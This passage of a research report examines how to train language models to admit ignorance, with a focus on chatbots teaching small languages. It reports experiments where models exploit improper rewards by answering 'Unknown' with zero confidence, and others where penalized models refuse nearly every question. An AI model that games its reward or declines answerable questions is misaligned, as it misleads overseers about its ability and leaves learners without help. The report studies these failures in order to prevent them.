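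The model therefore doesn't need to have an accurate estimate of its chance of being right beforehand. If it wrongly rates invented stems as almost certainly correct, it keeps losing points for them, and training makes such answers less likely. It can learn to abstain on similar questions if something in its internal state distinguishes them from questions it can answer. If nothing does, it can learn only a general level of caution.

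The scoring program also needs a way to check whether an answer is right. Matching answers exactly against a key works for sums, but it can mark a correct verb wrong because it is spelled differently. Penalizing such answers would train the model to withhold correct forms. If the key were copied from a faulty book, the model would be rewarded for confidently repeating the book's errors.

### How a reward can go wrong

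The simplest way to avoid a penalty for wrong answers is to abstain on everything. If a model starts out with one in ten verb forms right and *L* is 1, it loses an average of 0.8 points per question by answering, so it may learn to abstain before it learns the verbs. Once all its sampled replies to a question are "I don't know", they all score zero, and comparing them no longer pushes the model toward a different reply. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a small model end up abstaining on every logic puzzle when the penalty was 20. A developer could avoid this by starting with a low penalty or by including enough questions that the model can already answer.

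A reward of correctness minus squared error gives a model no reason to abstain on everything, since any honest attempt with some chance of being right has a positive expected reward. But a model trained this way will answer even when it has only a 5% chance of being right, so developers have to decide whether to show such answers and how to label them.

This reward also increases little when a weak model improves. Raising its accuracy on a type of question from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by only 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in both cases. Accuracy on questions about a small language will often be near the bottom of this range, so easier questions may have more influence on training.

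The reward for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones is also small. If six of ten verb forms are right, a model with 90% confidence in every form gets an average reward of 0.27. Lowering its confidence to 60% for every form raises this to 0.36. Separating the forms into the 80% and 40% groups raises it only to 0.40. Most of the gain comes from learning to be less confident about everything. A developer who watches only the average reward might think training had succeeded even if the model still could not tell a learner which forms to doubt.

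An unreliable scoring program can undermine either approach. OpenAI notes that when one language model grades another, it may accept a confident bluff as correct. In a small language, the grader may also be unable to recognize the right form, and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found that models used as graders graded more leniently in such languages. If the grader accepts most plausible inventions, a penalty for errors will rarely apply to them, and the reward for accurate confidence will train the model to express confidence in words that do not exist.

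## Does training to admit ignorance hold up in sparse domains?

Training a model to admit ignorance greatly reduces its wrong answers on questions like those in its training, but works less reliably on new kinds of questions. In an October 2026 study, the most successful method did well on one set of trivia questions, but on a second set it scored slightly worse than a model that never answers. The experiments used trivia, maths, logic and medical questions with known answers, and small languages have few such questions.

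### Fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones

Mohamadi and colleagues trained small Qwen models with penalties of 0 to 20 points for a wrong answer. They started with logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones, so it had learned which puzzles to avoid.

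With a penalty of 10, the model at first became far too cautious. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training but on only 10% by step 300, so a developer who stopped early would have seen a model that refused nearly every puzzle.

A somewhat larger model then trained on hard competition maths problems:

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
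| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 93% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

With a penalty of 1, the model gave about five fewer wrong answers per 100 problems and only one fewer right answer. Raising the penalty to 10 prevented another three or four wrong answers but lost about 25 right ones. A learner who can't check answers might accept that trade, but would hear "I don't know" in response to a third of all questions.

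Tan and colleagues tested rewards for stating confidence accurately, including Damani and colleagues' reward of correctness minus squared error. They trained three small models on maths problems and on questions about supplied texts. In one version they removed two of the texts at random, so that the model sometimes had to rely on memory. The table shows the accuracy of the smaller Qwen model they tested.

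| Reward | Texts removed, easy questions | Texts removed, hard questions | Advanced maths, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

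Damani and colleagues' reward hardly changed accuracy. On another set of maths problems, it also produced well-calibrated confidence, while rewarding correctness alone left the model overconfident.

Under the last two rewards in the table, a deliberate error can score higher than an honest attempt, and the models learned to exploit this. When the reward used twice the squared error, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions with texts removed and by more than half on the hard ones. Some models trained with such rewards ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

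Weighting all thresholds equally tended to make models less overconfident, as intended. But accuracy on the easier advanced maths questions fell from 53% to 33%. This reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, so a reward can make training harder even when it is sound in theory.

### Better answers or better abstention?

TruthRL, another method from 2026, trains a model with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues used it to train three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, then tested them on three sets of factual questions. The models had no documents to consult. The table averages the results for the three models.

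| Questions | Answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 14% |
| Natural Questions | 60% | 37% |
| PopQA | 28% | 29% |

PopQA is the closest of the three to a sparse domain because it includes many questions about little-known people and works. The models answered far fewer of its questions than of TriviaQA's, so they were more careful where they knew less. But the answers they gave were wrong about twice as often as on TriviaQA.

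Zhang and colleagues then asked whether this training had taught the models when to abstain or just how to answer better. The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined. The researchers did equally well without training by sampling several answers from the original model and withholding its answer when the samples disagreed most; 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. When both methods answered the same share of questions, TruthRL still had the lower error rate, 26.9% against 31.3%, because training had improved its answers.

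They therefore trained models only to answer correctly and left the decision to abstain to a separate probe of the model's internal numbers. This combination had a modest advantage over three versions of TruthRL at the same coverage. Its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it was better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The bigger benefit is that a developer can change the probe's threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with a higher or lower reward for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

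This approach still requires known answers, both to train the model and to fit the probe. Accuracy training also weakened some signals that don't require known answers. For Llama 3.1, token probabilities and agreement between samples often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe remained better at this because the researchers refitted it after training, using answers marked right or wrong.

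### Training the model or training a selector

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared three ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain. They did all the training on TriviaQA, then tested the model on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, which is built from questions people typed into Google.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning. Each prompt gave the model a confidence threshold and told it to answer only if its chance of being right was higher. They trained four versions three times each. The versions differed in how many sampled answers were compared at once, how many thresholds the model saw for each question, and whether the penalty changed with the threshold.

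The other two methods left the answering model unchanged. In the calibrated filter, the model answers and then judges whether its answer is true. A formula fitted on 500 questions converts the probability the model gives to "True" into an estimated chance that the answer is right, and the software shows the answer only if this estimate exceeds the threshold.

The learned selector works the same way, except that a trained copy of the model judges the answers. The researchers sampled four answers to each of 2,000 questions, marked all 8,000 as right or wrong, and trained the copy to predict the mark from the question and answer alone.

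Reinforcement learning used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and the main tests used 65% and 85%. At a threshold of 65%, a right answer scores 0.35 points, a wrong one −0.65 and abstaining 0. The table gives the score per 100 questions, averaged over the two test thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: score |
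|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed about 50% more answers than the filter, with a lower error rate. The difference was largest at the 85% threshold, where the filter answered two of 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 21% of them and got 11% of those wrong. The selector had 8,000 marked answers to learn from, but these alone don't explain its lead, because refitting the filter's formula to the same marks didn't improve the filter. The selector had learned something about the questions and answers that the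 model's original judgment didn't reflect.

Reinforcement learning made the model much more careful, but only one of the four versions scored above zero on TriviaQA. The ranking of the versions also changed between training runs, so the study does not show that any version is better than the others. In an earlier phase with different training, penalizing errors had clearly beaten rewarding right answers alone, by 17 points per 100 questions on TriviaQA and 31 on NQ-Open.

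Changing the threshold in the prompt had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 65% to 85% lowered coverage on TriviaQA by about two percentage points, both in the best version and in one whose penalty had stayed fixed throughout training.

The way reinforcement learning compares answers helps explain why. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and never abstains. At a threshold of 65%, right answers get a reward of 0.35 and wrong ones −0.65. At 85%, they get 0.15 and −0.85. Every reward falls by 0.20, so right and wrong answers are still one point apart, and training changes the model in the same way. The threshold affects training only if at least one of the eight replies is "I don't know".

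These results don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning, because the researchers cut its training set to 504 questions to save time, while the selector trained on all 2,000. The selector is still attractive for a developer with little money, because its three training runs took under two hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

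### What changed on the second set of questions

Every method scored below zero on NQ-Open, where Terven and colleagues used the formulas fitted on TriviaQA without adjusting them. At the 65% threshold, the selector's answers would lose points overall if more than 35% were wrong, and 46% were. At the 85% threshold, the limit was 15%, and 34% were wrong.

The selector kept most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the unfamiliar NQ-Open questions, although its calibration did not carry over. Its AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the original model's judgment, and was slightly higher than the original model's 0.78 on TriviaQA.

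This is a serious failure for a learner who trusts the stated confidence. The researchers also tested higher thresholds on 200 questions from each set. At 90%, only 1.6% of the selector's TriviaQA answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, it showed 13 answers across the three training runs, and five were wrong. Thirteen answers are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but showing them with 90% confidence would probably have misled the user.

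Some of the apparent errors were correct answers that the software rejected because they didn't match a listed wording. Terven and colleagues later reviewed 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing a verdict on each and one person checking it. They found that 40 of the 62 responses the software had marked wrong were right. They chose the sample to include different kinds of response, so this share does not apply to the whole test. Correcting the reviewed answers raised the selector's NQ-Open score from −1.2 to −0.4, with a margin of error that includes zero. The selector may therefore be about as good as never answering, but the study does not show that it is better.

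### Keeping a model from refusing everything

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop penalized models from abstaining on every question. Once a model almost always abstains, the usual method barely pushes it back towards answering.

Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with logarithms of probabilities. If *c* is the value of abstaining, between 0 and 1, training maximizes

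$$(1-c)\,\ln P(\text{right})+c\,\ln\bigl(1-P(\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the model abstains on a question 99% of the time and answers correctly the other 1%. If it starts answering correctly 2% of the time, its average reward rises by only 0.006. The formula above rises by 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42, so training on it strongly favors further attempts to answer.

Arora and colleagues trained small Qwen models on maths problems. With the usual method and *c* at 0.4, the smaller model ended up abstaining on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it got 21% right and abstained on 58%. On AIME, a hard maths competition, the larger model got 79.1% of the problems wrong at its boldest setting and 8.9% at its most cautious, while the share of problems it got right fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the boldest setting never abstained, the most cautious one got about 18% right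 and 9% wrong, so about a third of the answers it gave were still wrong.

One model covered all these settings. Each training problem came with a sentence such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", and the model learned to match its caution to the sentence. By contrast, Terven and colleagues' models had hardly responded to a stated threshold.

A model learning a small language could easily start with only 1% of its answers right, so this method may be particularly useful there. But it can only strengthen right answers that the model already gives sometimes. For example, if none of the sampled replies contains the correct verb, training can't teach the model that verb, though it can still teach it to decline the question.

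A model can also decline to answer too often. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model sometimes said "I don't know" to questions it usually got right when it answered. Their method gives a high reward for abstaining if most of the other sampled answers to the same question are wrong, and a low reward if most are right. It also penalizes errors more when the token probabilities are high. The method reduced the expected calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. The models could consult documents, so the result is more relevant to a chatbot that searches a grammar book than to one that answers from memory.

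### How often leading chatbots admit ignorance

All the models in these experiments were small enough for a university to train. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often the leading commercial models admit ignorance. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and a refusal scores zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test appeared in November 2025, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

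The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not right, including refusals and partly right answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, that is 70% of 32, or about 22 wrong answers.

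Claude Fable 5.1 comes very close to this example. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, puts the model's accuracy at 68%, the highest of any model, and its score at 46, so it must have given about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives figures from the original version, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the corresponding figures for an older Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows all these figures as rounded numbers of responses per 100 questions.

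| Model | Version | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 88% | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 51% | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Original | 15% | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 69% | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 11% | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 4% | at most 48 | 2 | at least 50 |

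Artificial Analysis lists only the top three models for each measure, and Argon is not among them for accuracy on the new version. Its accuracy can be no higher than about 48%, because with a hallucination rate of 4%, a higher accuracy would have put Argon in the top three for overall score, and it is not listed there either.

Argon gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro while getting nearly as many right. Artificial Analysis does not explain what training produced this, so we can't credit the result to any of the rewards above. Argon's fall from 15% to 4% is also unexplained, though the change of questions may account for some of it.

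On the original version, Argon's overall score of 42 was almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 43, because the test deducts only one point for an error. A learner who cannot check the answers would probably want a larger deduction. If the test deducted three points for each error, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis.

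In a sparse domain, the hallucination rate matters more than accuracy because there are so many questions the model can't answer correctly. Suppose a learner asks two models for the same 100 verb forms, and each model knows 30 of them. If one has a hallucination rate of 70%, it gives wrong forms for 49 of the other 70, and only 38% of the forms it gives are right. If the other has a rate of 4%, it gives about three wrong forms, and 91% are right. This assumes that each model's rate stays the same when the subject changes. AA-Omniscience does not test this, because its questions come from well-documented professional subjects.

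### Who would mark the answers?

All the training methods above need questions with known answers. Programs can generate logic puzzles with their solutions, and trivia collections come with lists of accepted answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language model wrote the test's questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. For a small language, the only sources for such questions may be one dictionary and a short grammar.

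A developer could make an answer key from the dictionary, but it would cover only words the learner can already look up. The learner needs the chatbot for other words and for forms the dictionary leaves out. A model probably knows the dictionary's words better, so a threshold set on them would be too low for the others, much as thresholds set on TriviaQA were too low for NQ-Open.

If the grammar is well described, a program could generate thousands of regular verb forms from known stems. Training on these might make a model's confidence in its verb endings more accurate. It would not help with irregular verbs or with invented ones like the Irish *shraitheamar*.

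Marking answers is also difficult. Even in English, and with lists of accepted wordings, Terven and colleagues' software rejected many correct answers. Competing spellings would make this worse. The researchers also tried a language model as the marker but decided against it because it gave the expected verdict in only 44 of 56 test cases.

A competent speaker could mark the answers instead. Terven and colleagues' selector needed 8,000 marked answers for training and 500 for calibration. At half a minute per answer, marking all 8,500 would take about 70 hours, and marking only the 500 would take about four. Many communities could realistically manage four hours, but 70 may be too much to ask of the few people who can do the work.

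### Can a model learn caution elsewhere?

Developers could avoid most of this work if a model that learned to abstain in well-documented subjects also did so in a small language. There is some evidence that abstention transfers in this way. Arora and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on AbstentionBench, a set of questions from fields such as history, medicine and geography, many of which have no answer or lack necessary details. At its most cautious setting, the model scored 0.68 out of 1 for abstaining on the right questions, compared with 0.59 for a standard Qwen model of the same size. Mohamadi and colleagues also report that models trained on one set of medical questions showed the same trade-off between errors and abstentions on another set.

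Both results come from settings unlike the learner's. Many AbstentionBench questions are unanswerable for anyone, and a model can often tell this from the wording. A request for a verb form has an answer, but its wording doesn't show when the model doesn't know it. The two medical datasets cover the same subject, so a model can recognize much of what it saw in training.

The move from TriviaQA to NQ-Open is a better guide, because both sets have answers that the model may or may not know. Even this small change, between two sets of English factual questions, made the confidence thresholds unreliable. Moving to another language can also damage the ranking, as it did when Kyriakou and colleagues applied their French probe to Japanese.

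A model trained elsewhere will therefore probably be somewhat more careful in a small language, but the answers it gives with 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time. A developer could take a selector trained on English questions and reset its thresholds using a few hundred answers marked by a speaker of the small language. Terven and colleagues did not try this on NQ-Open, but the selector's good ranking there suggests that new thresholds could have helped. In Du and colleagues' tests, as few as 50 marked questions per language brought accuracy close to its target, although those languages had far more text.

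The speaker's marks would also show whether the selector ranks answers in the new language well enough for any threshold to help. If it rates invented verbs as highly as real ones, the safe choice is to withhold all the verbs.

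## What should the model say and show to a learner who cannot check?

A chatbot should tell this learner where each form comes from, because the model's confidence is a poor guide to which forms are wrong. A source may list the form, a published rule may produce it, or the model may be guessing. Software can check the first two without relying on the model's confidence. Three simpler policies are to give a best guess and mark the confidence, to give only what a source supports, and to decline and send the learner to speakers. Which is best depends on how much harm a wrong form does.

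### One wrong form in every lesson

Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of forms right, which would be an excellent result for a small language. A lesson with 20 new forms will contain one wrong form on average. If errors are independent, about 64% of lessons will contain at least one, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. After 30 lessons, the learner will have practised about 30 wrong forms among 600 without knowing which they are. To average one wrong form every ten lessons, the chatbot would need 99.5% accuracy.

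Errors in grammar often come in groups. A model that uses the wrong plural ending may get a whole lesson on plurals wrong and the next few lessons right. The average number of errors can be the same as if they were scattered across lessons, but the learner picks up a false rule and applies it to new nouns.

The harm also depends on what the learner does with the form. A fluent speaker who hears a wrong verb may correct it, but the mistake may never be corrected if the learner teaches it to three children or prints it in a course book like those Amazon sold for Abenaki.

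Withholding forms has a drawback too. WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* describes how Jared Coleman, the computer scientist behind the Sunaŵi wiki, found an archive of his tribe's language, Owens Valley Paiute, with an old dictionary and recordings of elders, including his great-great-great-grandfather. Coleman knew a few words but couldn't understand the recordings, and he decided to learn the language from the archive. Others in his position might give up without help.

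If a right form is worth 1 and a wrong one does harm *L*, giving a form is worthwhile when its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), the same threshold as for a test that penalizes errors. When the learner has no other teacher, a right form is worth more because the learner can't get it elsewhere, but a wrong one also does more harm because nobody will correct it. The lack of another teacher therefore doesn't by itself justify more guessing.

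The learner's purpose matters as well. Someone reading an ancestor's letter can test a guessed word against the rest of the sentence and loses little if it doesn't fit, but someone choosing an inscription for a gravestone needs to be almost certain.

### What developers want from their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't quantify how much better each outcome is than the next, so a developer can't use it to calculate how confident a model should be before it answers.

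OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express doubt whenever this would or should change what the user does. Doubt about a verb that a learner is going to memorize clearly meets this standard. By default, OpenAI prefers phrases such as "I think" to percentages. In Kale's test of obscure local facts, percentages barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so this learner loses little without them.

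One example in the document, a request for an MD5 hash, resembles a request for an irregular verb. An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a fixed procedure computes from a text. Without a program to run the procedure, a model mostly has to rely on memory. OpenAI wants the model to give the hash of "hello", which is widespread on the web, but to say it isn't sure of the hash of "gremlin" and recommend a program that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even if the model says "I believe" first.

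Anyone can run such a program in seconds, but the learner may have nobody to ask about a verb. OpenAI also mentions ChatGPT's general notice that users should check important facts, but this learner can't check them.

OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. That guidance is relevant when a learner asks for an explanation of the dual in a language that has none. The notes also report that a March 2026 update to one ChatGPT model reduced "unnecessary" caveats in response to user feedback, but a caveat that most users find tiresome may be the only warning this learner gets.

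In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic similarly wants its model, Claude, to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implications. A chatbot would create such an impression if it cited a dictionary for a verb's stem in a way that suggested the dictionary also listed the inflected form.

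Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are given to avoid controversy or placate people. A warning on every form comes close to this if it is there to protect the developer from complaints. Anthropic also wants Claude to show the reasoning that actually led to its answer. A chatbot that guesses a verb and then looks for a rule to justify it would fall short of that.

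Models don't always meet these norms. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance with the whole Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything from honesty to style, so they don't show how often a model admits that it doesn't know a verb.

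### What speakers want

Coleman told WHYY that people should never assume ChatGPT is accurate, because it often makes things up and users can't tell when. Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, described entering a Māori sentence that means "Men and women hold on to the land" into a popular translation tool, which returned "white man, white woman, keep the land". Jones noticed the mistake because he had written the sentence. A learner translating someone else's sentence would have taken it to mean something very different.

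Jones argues that Indigenous people should set the standard for translation quality in their languages. If this applied to a teaching chatbot, the community would decide how much harm a wrong form does, and so how sure the model must be before it teaches a form. A community with many young learners and few elders might allow only recorded forms, while another might also accept unrecorded forms that follow a regular rule.

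Jones also thinks communities should own their language data. On this view, a developer needs a community's agreement before its chatbot quotes the community's dictionary or recordings, so even a well-sourced answer can be unacceptable.

Both men build AI tools for their own languages, so they don't object to AI as such. They can't speak for every community, and some may not want a chatbot to teach their language at all.

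### Guess, quote or decline

Suppose a learner asks for 20 forms. The dictionary and grammar list five of them. Another ten follow from a published rule that works for 90% of such words. The model can only guess the last five, and one guess in five is right.

| Policy | Right forms given | Wrong forms given | Forms withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all forms | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Give recorded and rule-based forms | 14 | 1 | 5 |
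| Give only recorded forms | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Decline and refer to speakers | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The guesses add one right form and four wrong ones, so they are worth giving only if a wrong form does less than a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. The rule-based forms add nine right forms and one wrong one, so they are worth giving unless a wrong form does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The second policy therefore seems best for most lessons.

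Giving a best guess and marking how confident the model is would be a better policy if the marks showed which forms were wrong. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on a model's own uncertainty did this poorly. In this example, the marks would depend on whether a source or rule supports the form, which is easier to establish than whether the model "knows" it.

Giving only recorded forms is the safest way to teach, but it leaves out most of the lesson. If a language's dictionary lists each verb in only one form, a learner limited to those forms could hardly build a sentence. This policy makes more sense for an inscription or a published course.

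The model should decline every question if there are no reliable sources and it does little better than chance, or if the community has asked for this. The learner then needs someone real to ask. A model can make up the name of a language programme as easily as it can make up a verb, so the developer should store a list of people and organizations that have agreed to take questions.

### Quoting a dictionary

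The simplest substitute for the learner's own check is a quotation. Software searches a digitized dictionary for the English word and for the form the model proposes, then shows the matching entry unchanged, with its page number. The model may choose which entry to look up, but it shouldn't write the quotation from memory, because it could invent the wording, the page or the whole book. A program can compare each quotation with the dictionary file and remove any that don't match.

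A genuine quotation from a dictionary can still mislead. It may confirm the stem when the learner asked for an inflected form, or record a form from another dialect. The dictionary may be wrong, or a faulty scan may have changed a letter. If the spelling has changed since publication, the search may miss a word that the dictionary contains. People tend to trust answers with references, even when the references are irrelevant, so the reply should state which claim the entry supports. If the language has no dictionary, the developer needs another method.

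### Putting the grammar in the prompt

A published grammar can help with forms that no dictionary lists. The software finds the relevant passage and adds it to the prompt, and the model applies the rule. *LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reasoning with 19,612 examples from grammars of 18 little-documented languages. Models had to choose the word missing from each example sentence from four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

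They first added glosses for the other words, then the passage from the grammar that the sentence illustrated, with the answer hidden, and finally an English translation of the sentence.

| Information in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1 32B | o4-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 39.6% | 41.7% | 29.6% |
| With glosses | 48.2% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
| With glosses and grammar passage | 65.5% | 57.3% | 39.4% |
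| With glosses, passage and translation | 81.2% | 73.9% | 50.3% |

The grammar passage improved every model and raised the best model's score by 17 points. With the passage, accuracy was fairly similar across languages. But when GPT-4o had to rely on memory, its knowledge of grammar varied greatly between Hebrew and Maricopa. Supplying the rule may therefore help most in languages for which the model had little training text.

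At 81% accuracy, a model would still make about four mistakes in a lesson of 20 forms. A learner's question also doesn't come with four options, one of them correct. On the other hand, a real grammar passage might contain the exact form the learner wants, and Yang and colleagues did not test the largest models available at the time.

A beginner would not notice some of the best model's mistakes. For "I see my three goats that you gave to me" in Moloko, a language of Cameroon, it chose a verb that means "gave to you". In Ulwa, a language of Papua New Guinea, it chose *maweka* for "also" instead of *moweka*. The model also had trouble with the dense abbreviations that linguists use, which a developer could explain in the prompt. A harder problem to fix is that a passage often depends on other sections of the grammar, so the software may supply a rule without its exceptions.

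Stronger models can follow quite unfamiliar rules. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the specifications of a deliberately difficult invented language, including its object-first word order. But the models' average error score was 85 on that language, compared with 28 on the easiest, which had the features of Welsh, so a developer would have to test the chosen model on the particular grammar.

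### Running a form through an analyser

A morphological analyser is a program that splits words into parts and identifies each part. Linguists give it a list of stems, rules for which prefixes and endings each kind of stem takes, and rules for how sounds change where parts meet. For any word form, it returns every analysis the rules allow, or rejects the form if there is none.

*Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes an analyser for the Nawatl spoken in Santa Ana Tlacotenco, Mexico. One verb in this variety can mark the subject, the object, a reflexive, the tense and a direction. A translation model trained on only 2,665 pairs of translated sentences would struggle to learn all these combinations. The analyser gives the model information about word structure, but a similar program could check the word forms a chatbot writes.

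Suppose the learner asks for "I know him". The chatbot proposes a form, and the analyser returns the verb "know" with the subject "he" and the object "me". The form is a real word, but it doesn't match the request, so the software rejects it. An analyser could also have caught the invented Irish verb *shraitheamar*, because it would list *sraith* as a noun, not a verb.

How much this helps depends on the list of stems. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 forms and 60 are right. The analyser accepts 54 of these and rejects six because their stems aren't on its list. It also accepts six of the 40 wrong forms, perhaps because nobody has marked those verbs as irregular. Using the analyser raises the share of right forms from 60% to 90% but discards six right ones. If the language has no analyser, a linguist has to write one, which requires a good description of the grammar.

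### Restricting what the model can write

A developer can also prevent some errors by limiting the model's choices. For example, Alper and colleagues' system, CWoMP, chooses labels from a stored list of word parts and their meanings.

The researchers measured errors as the number of labels someone would have to add, delete or change, divided by the number in the correct version. For Lezgi, the rate was 0.26 with the unrestricted GlossLM and 0.19 with CWoMP. It fell to 0.14 when the researchers added parts that occurred in the test sentences but not in training. For Gitksan, the rate was 0.68 with GlossLM and 0.54 with CWoMP and the added parts. Nearly all of the improvement for Gitksan came from the additions, so restricting the output did little by itself. In practice, someone would have to know which parts were missing to add them.

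Restriction also makes variant spellings hard to handle. In Uspanteko, a Mayan language of Guatemala, a word for "grandmother" appeared as *tiit'* in the training data but as *tit'* in the test data, and the system could not recognize the second spelling.

CWoMP explains existing words but does not compose new ones. A chatbot that writes needs both a list of word parts and rules for combining them. Without the rules, it could still produce *shraitheamar*.

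Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues built such rules into a program for Owens Valley Paiute (*LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages*, 2024). The user chooses a subject, a verb, an object and their endings from lists. After each choice, the program removes options that no longer fit. For example, it doesn't offer an object if the verb can't take one.

One possible sentence is *kamü-uu wo'abi-neika a-düka-ti*, "the jackrabbit is eating the worm". The ending *-uu* means the jackrabbit is not present, and *-neika* means the worm is. The prefix *a-* on the verb must match *-neika*, and the program enforces this.

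The language model never writes any Paiute. To translate a finished sentence, it receives an English description of each part and turns these into normal English. GPT-3.5 did this correctly for 98 of 100 randomly built sentences. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the Paiute, which depends entirely on the hand-written rules.

To translate from English, the model breaks the user's text into simple sentences, and the program builds them in Paiute. If the vocabulary lacks a word, that word stays in English, in brackets. For example, "A bird will migrate" becomes *[migrate]-wei tsiipa-uu*. The learner can see which word is missing and still gets the verb ending and the word for "bird".

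The system then translates the result back into English so the user can check the meaning. In this example, it produced "That bird will migrate", which gave no sign that the Paiute sentence lacked a verb. Learners should therefore look for brackets and not rely on the English version.

This safety comes with a very limited range of expression. The entire vocabulary fits on one page, and the system drops adjectives, adverbs and prepositions. One example in its prompt turns a sentence about two men walking their dogs at Starbucks yesterday into short statements that omit the number of men, the place and the day. The Paiute sentences may all follow the rules and still leave out much of what the learner wanted to say.

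### Review by speakers

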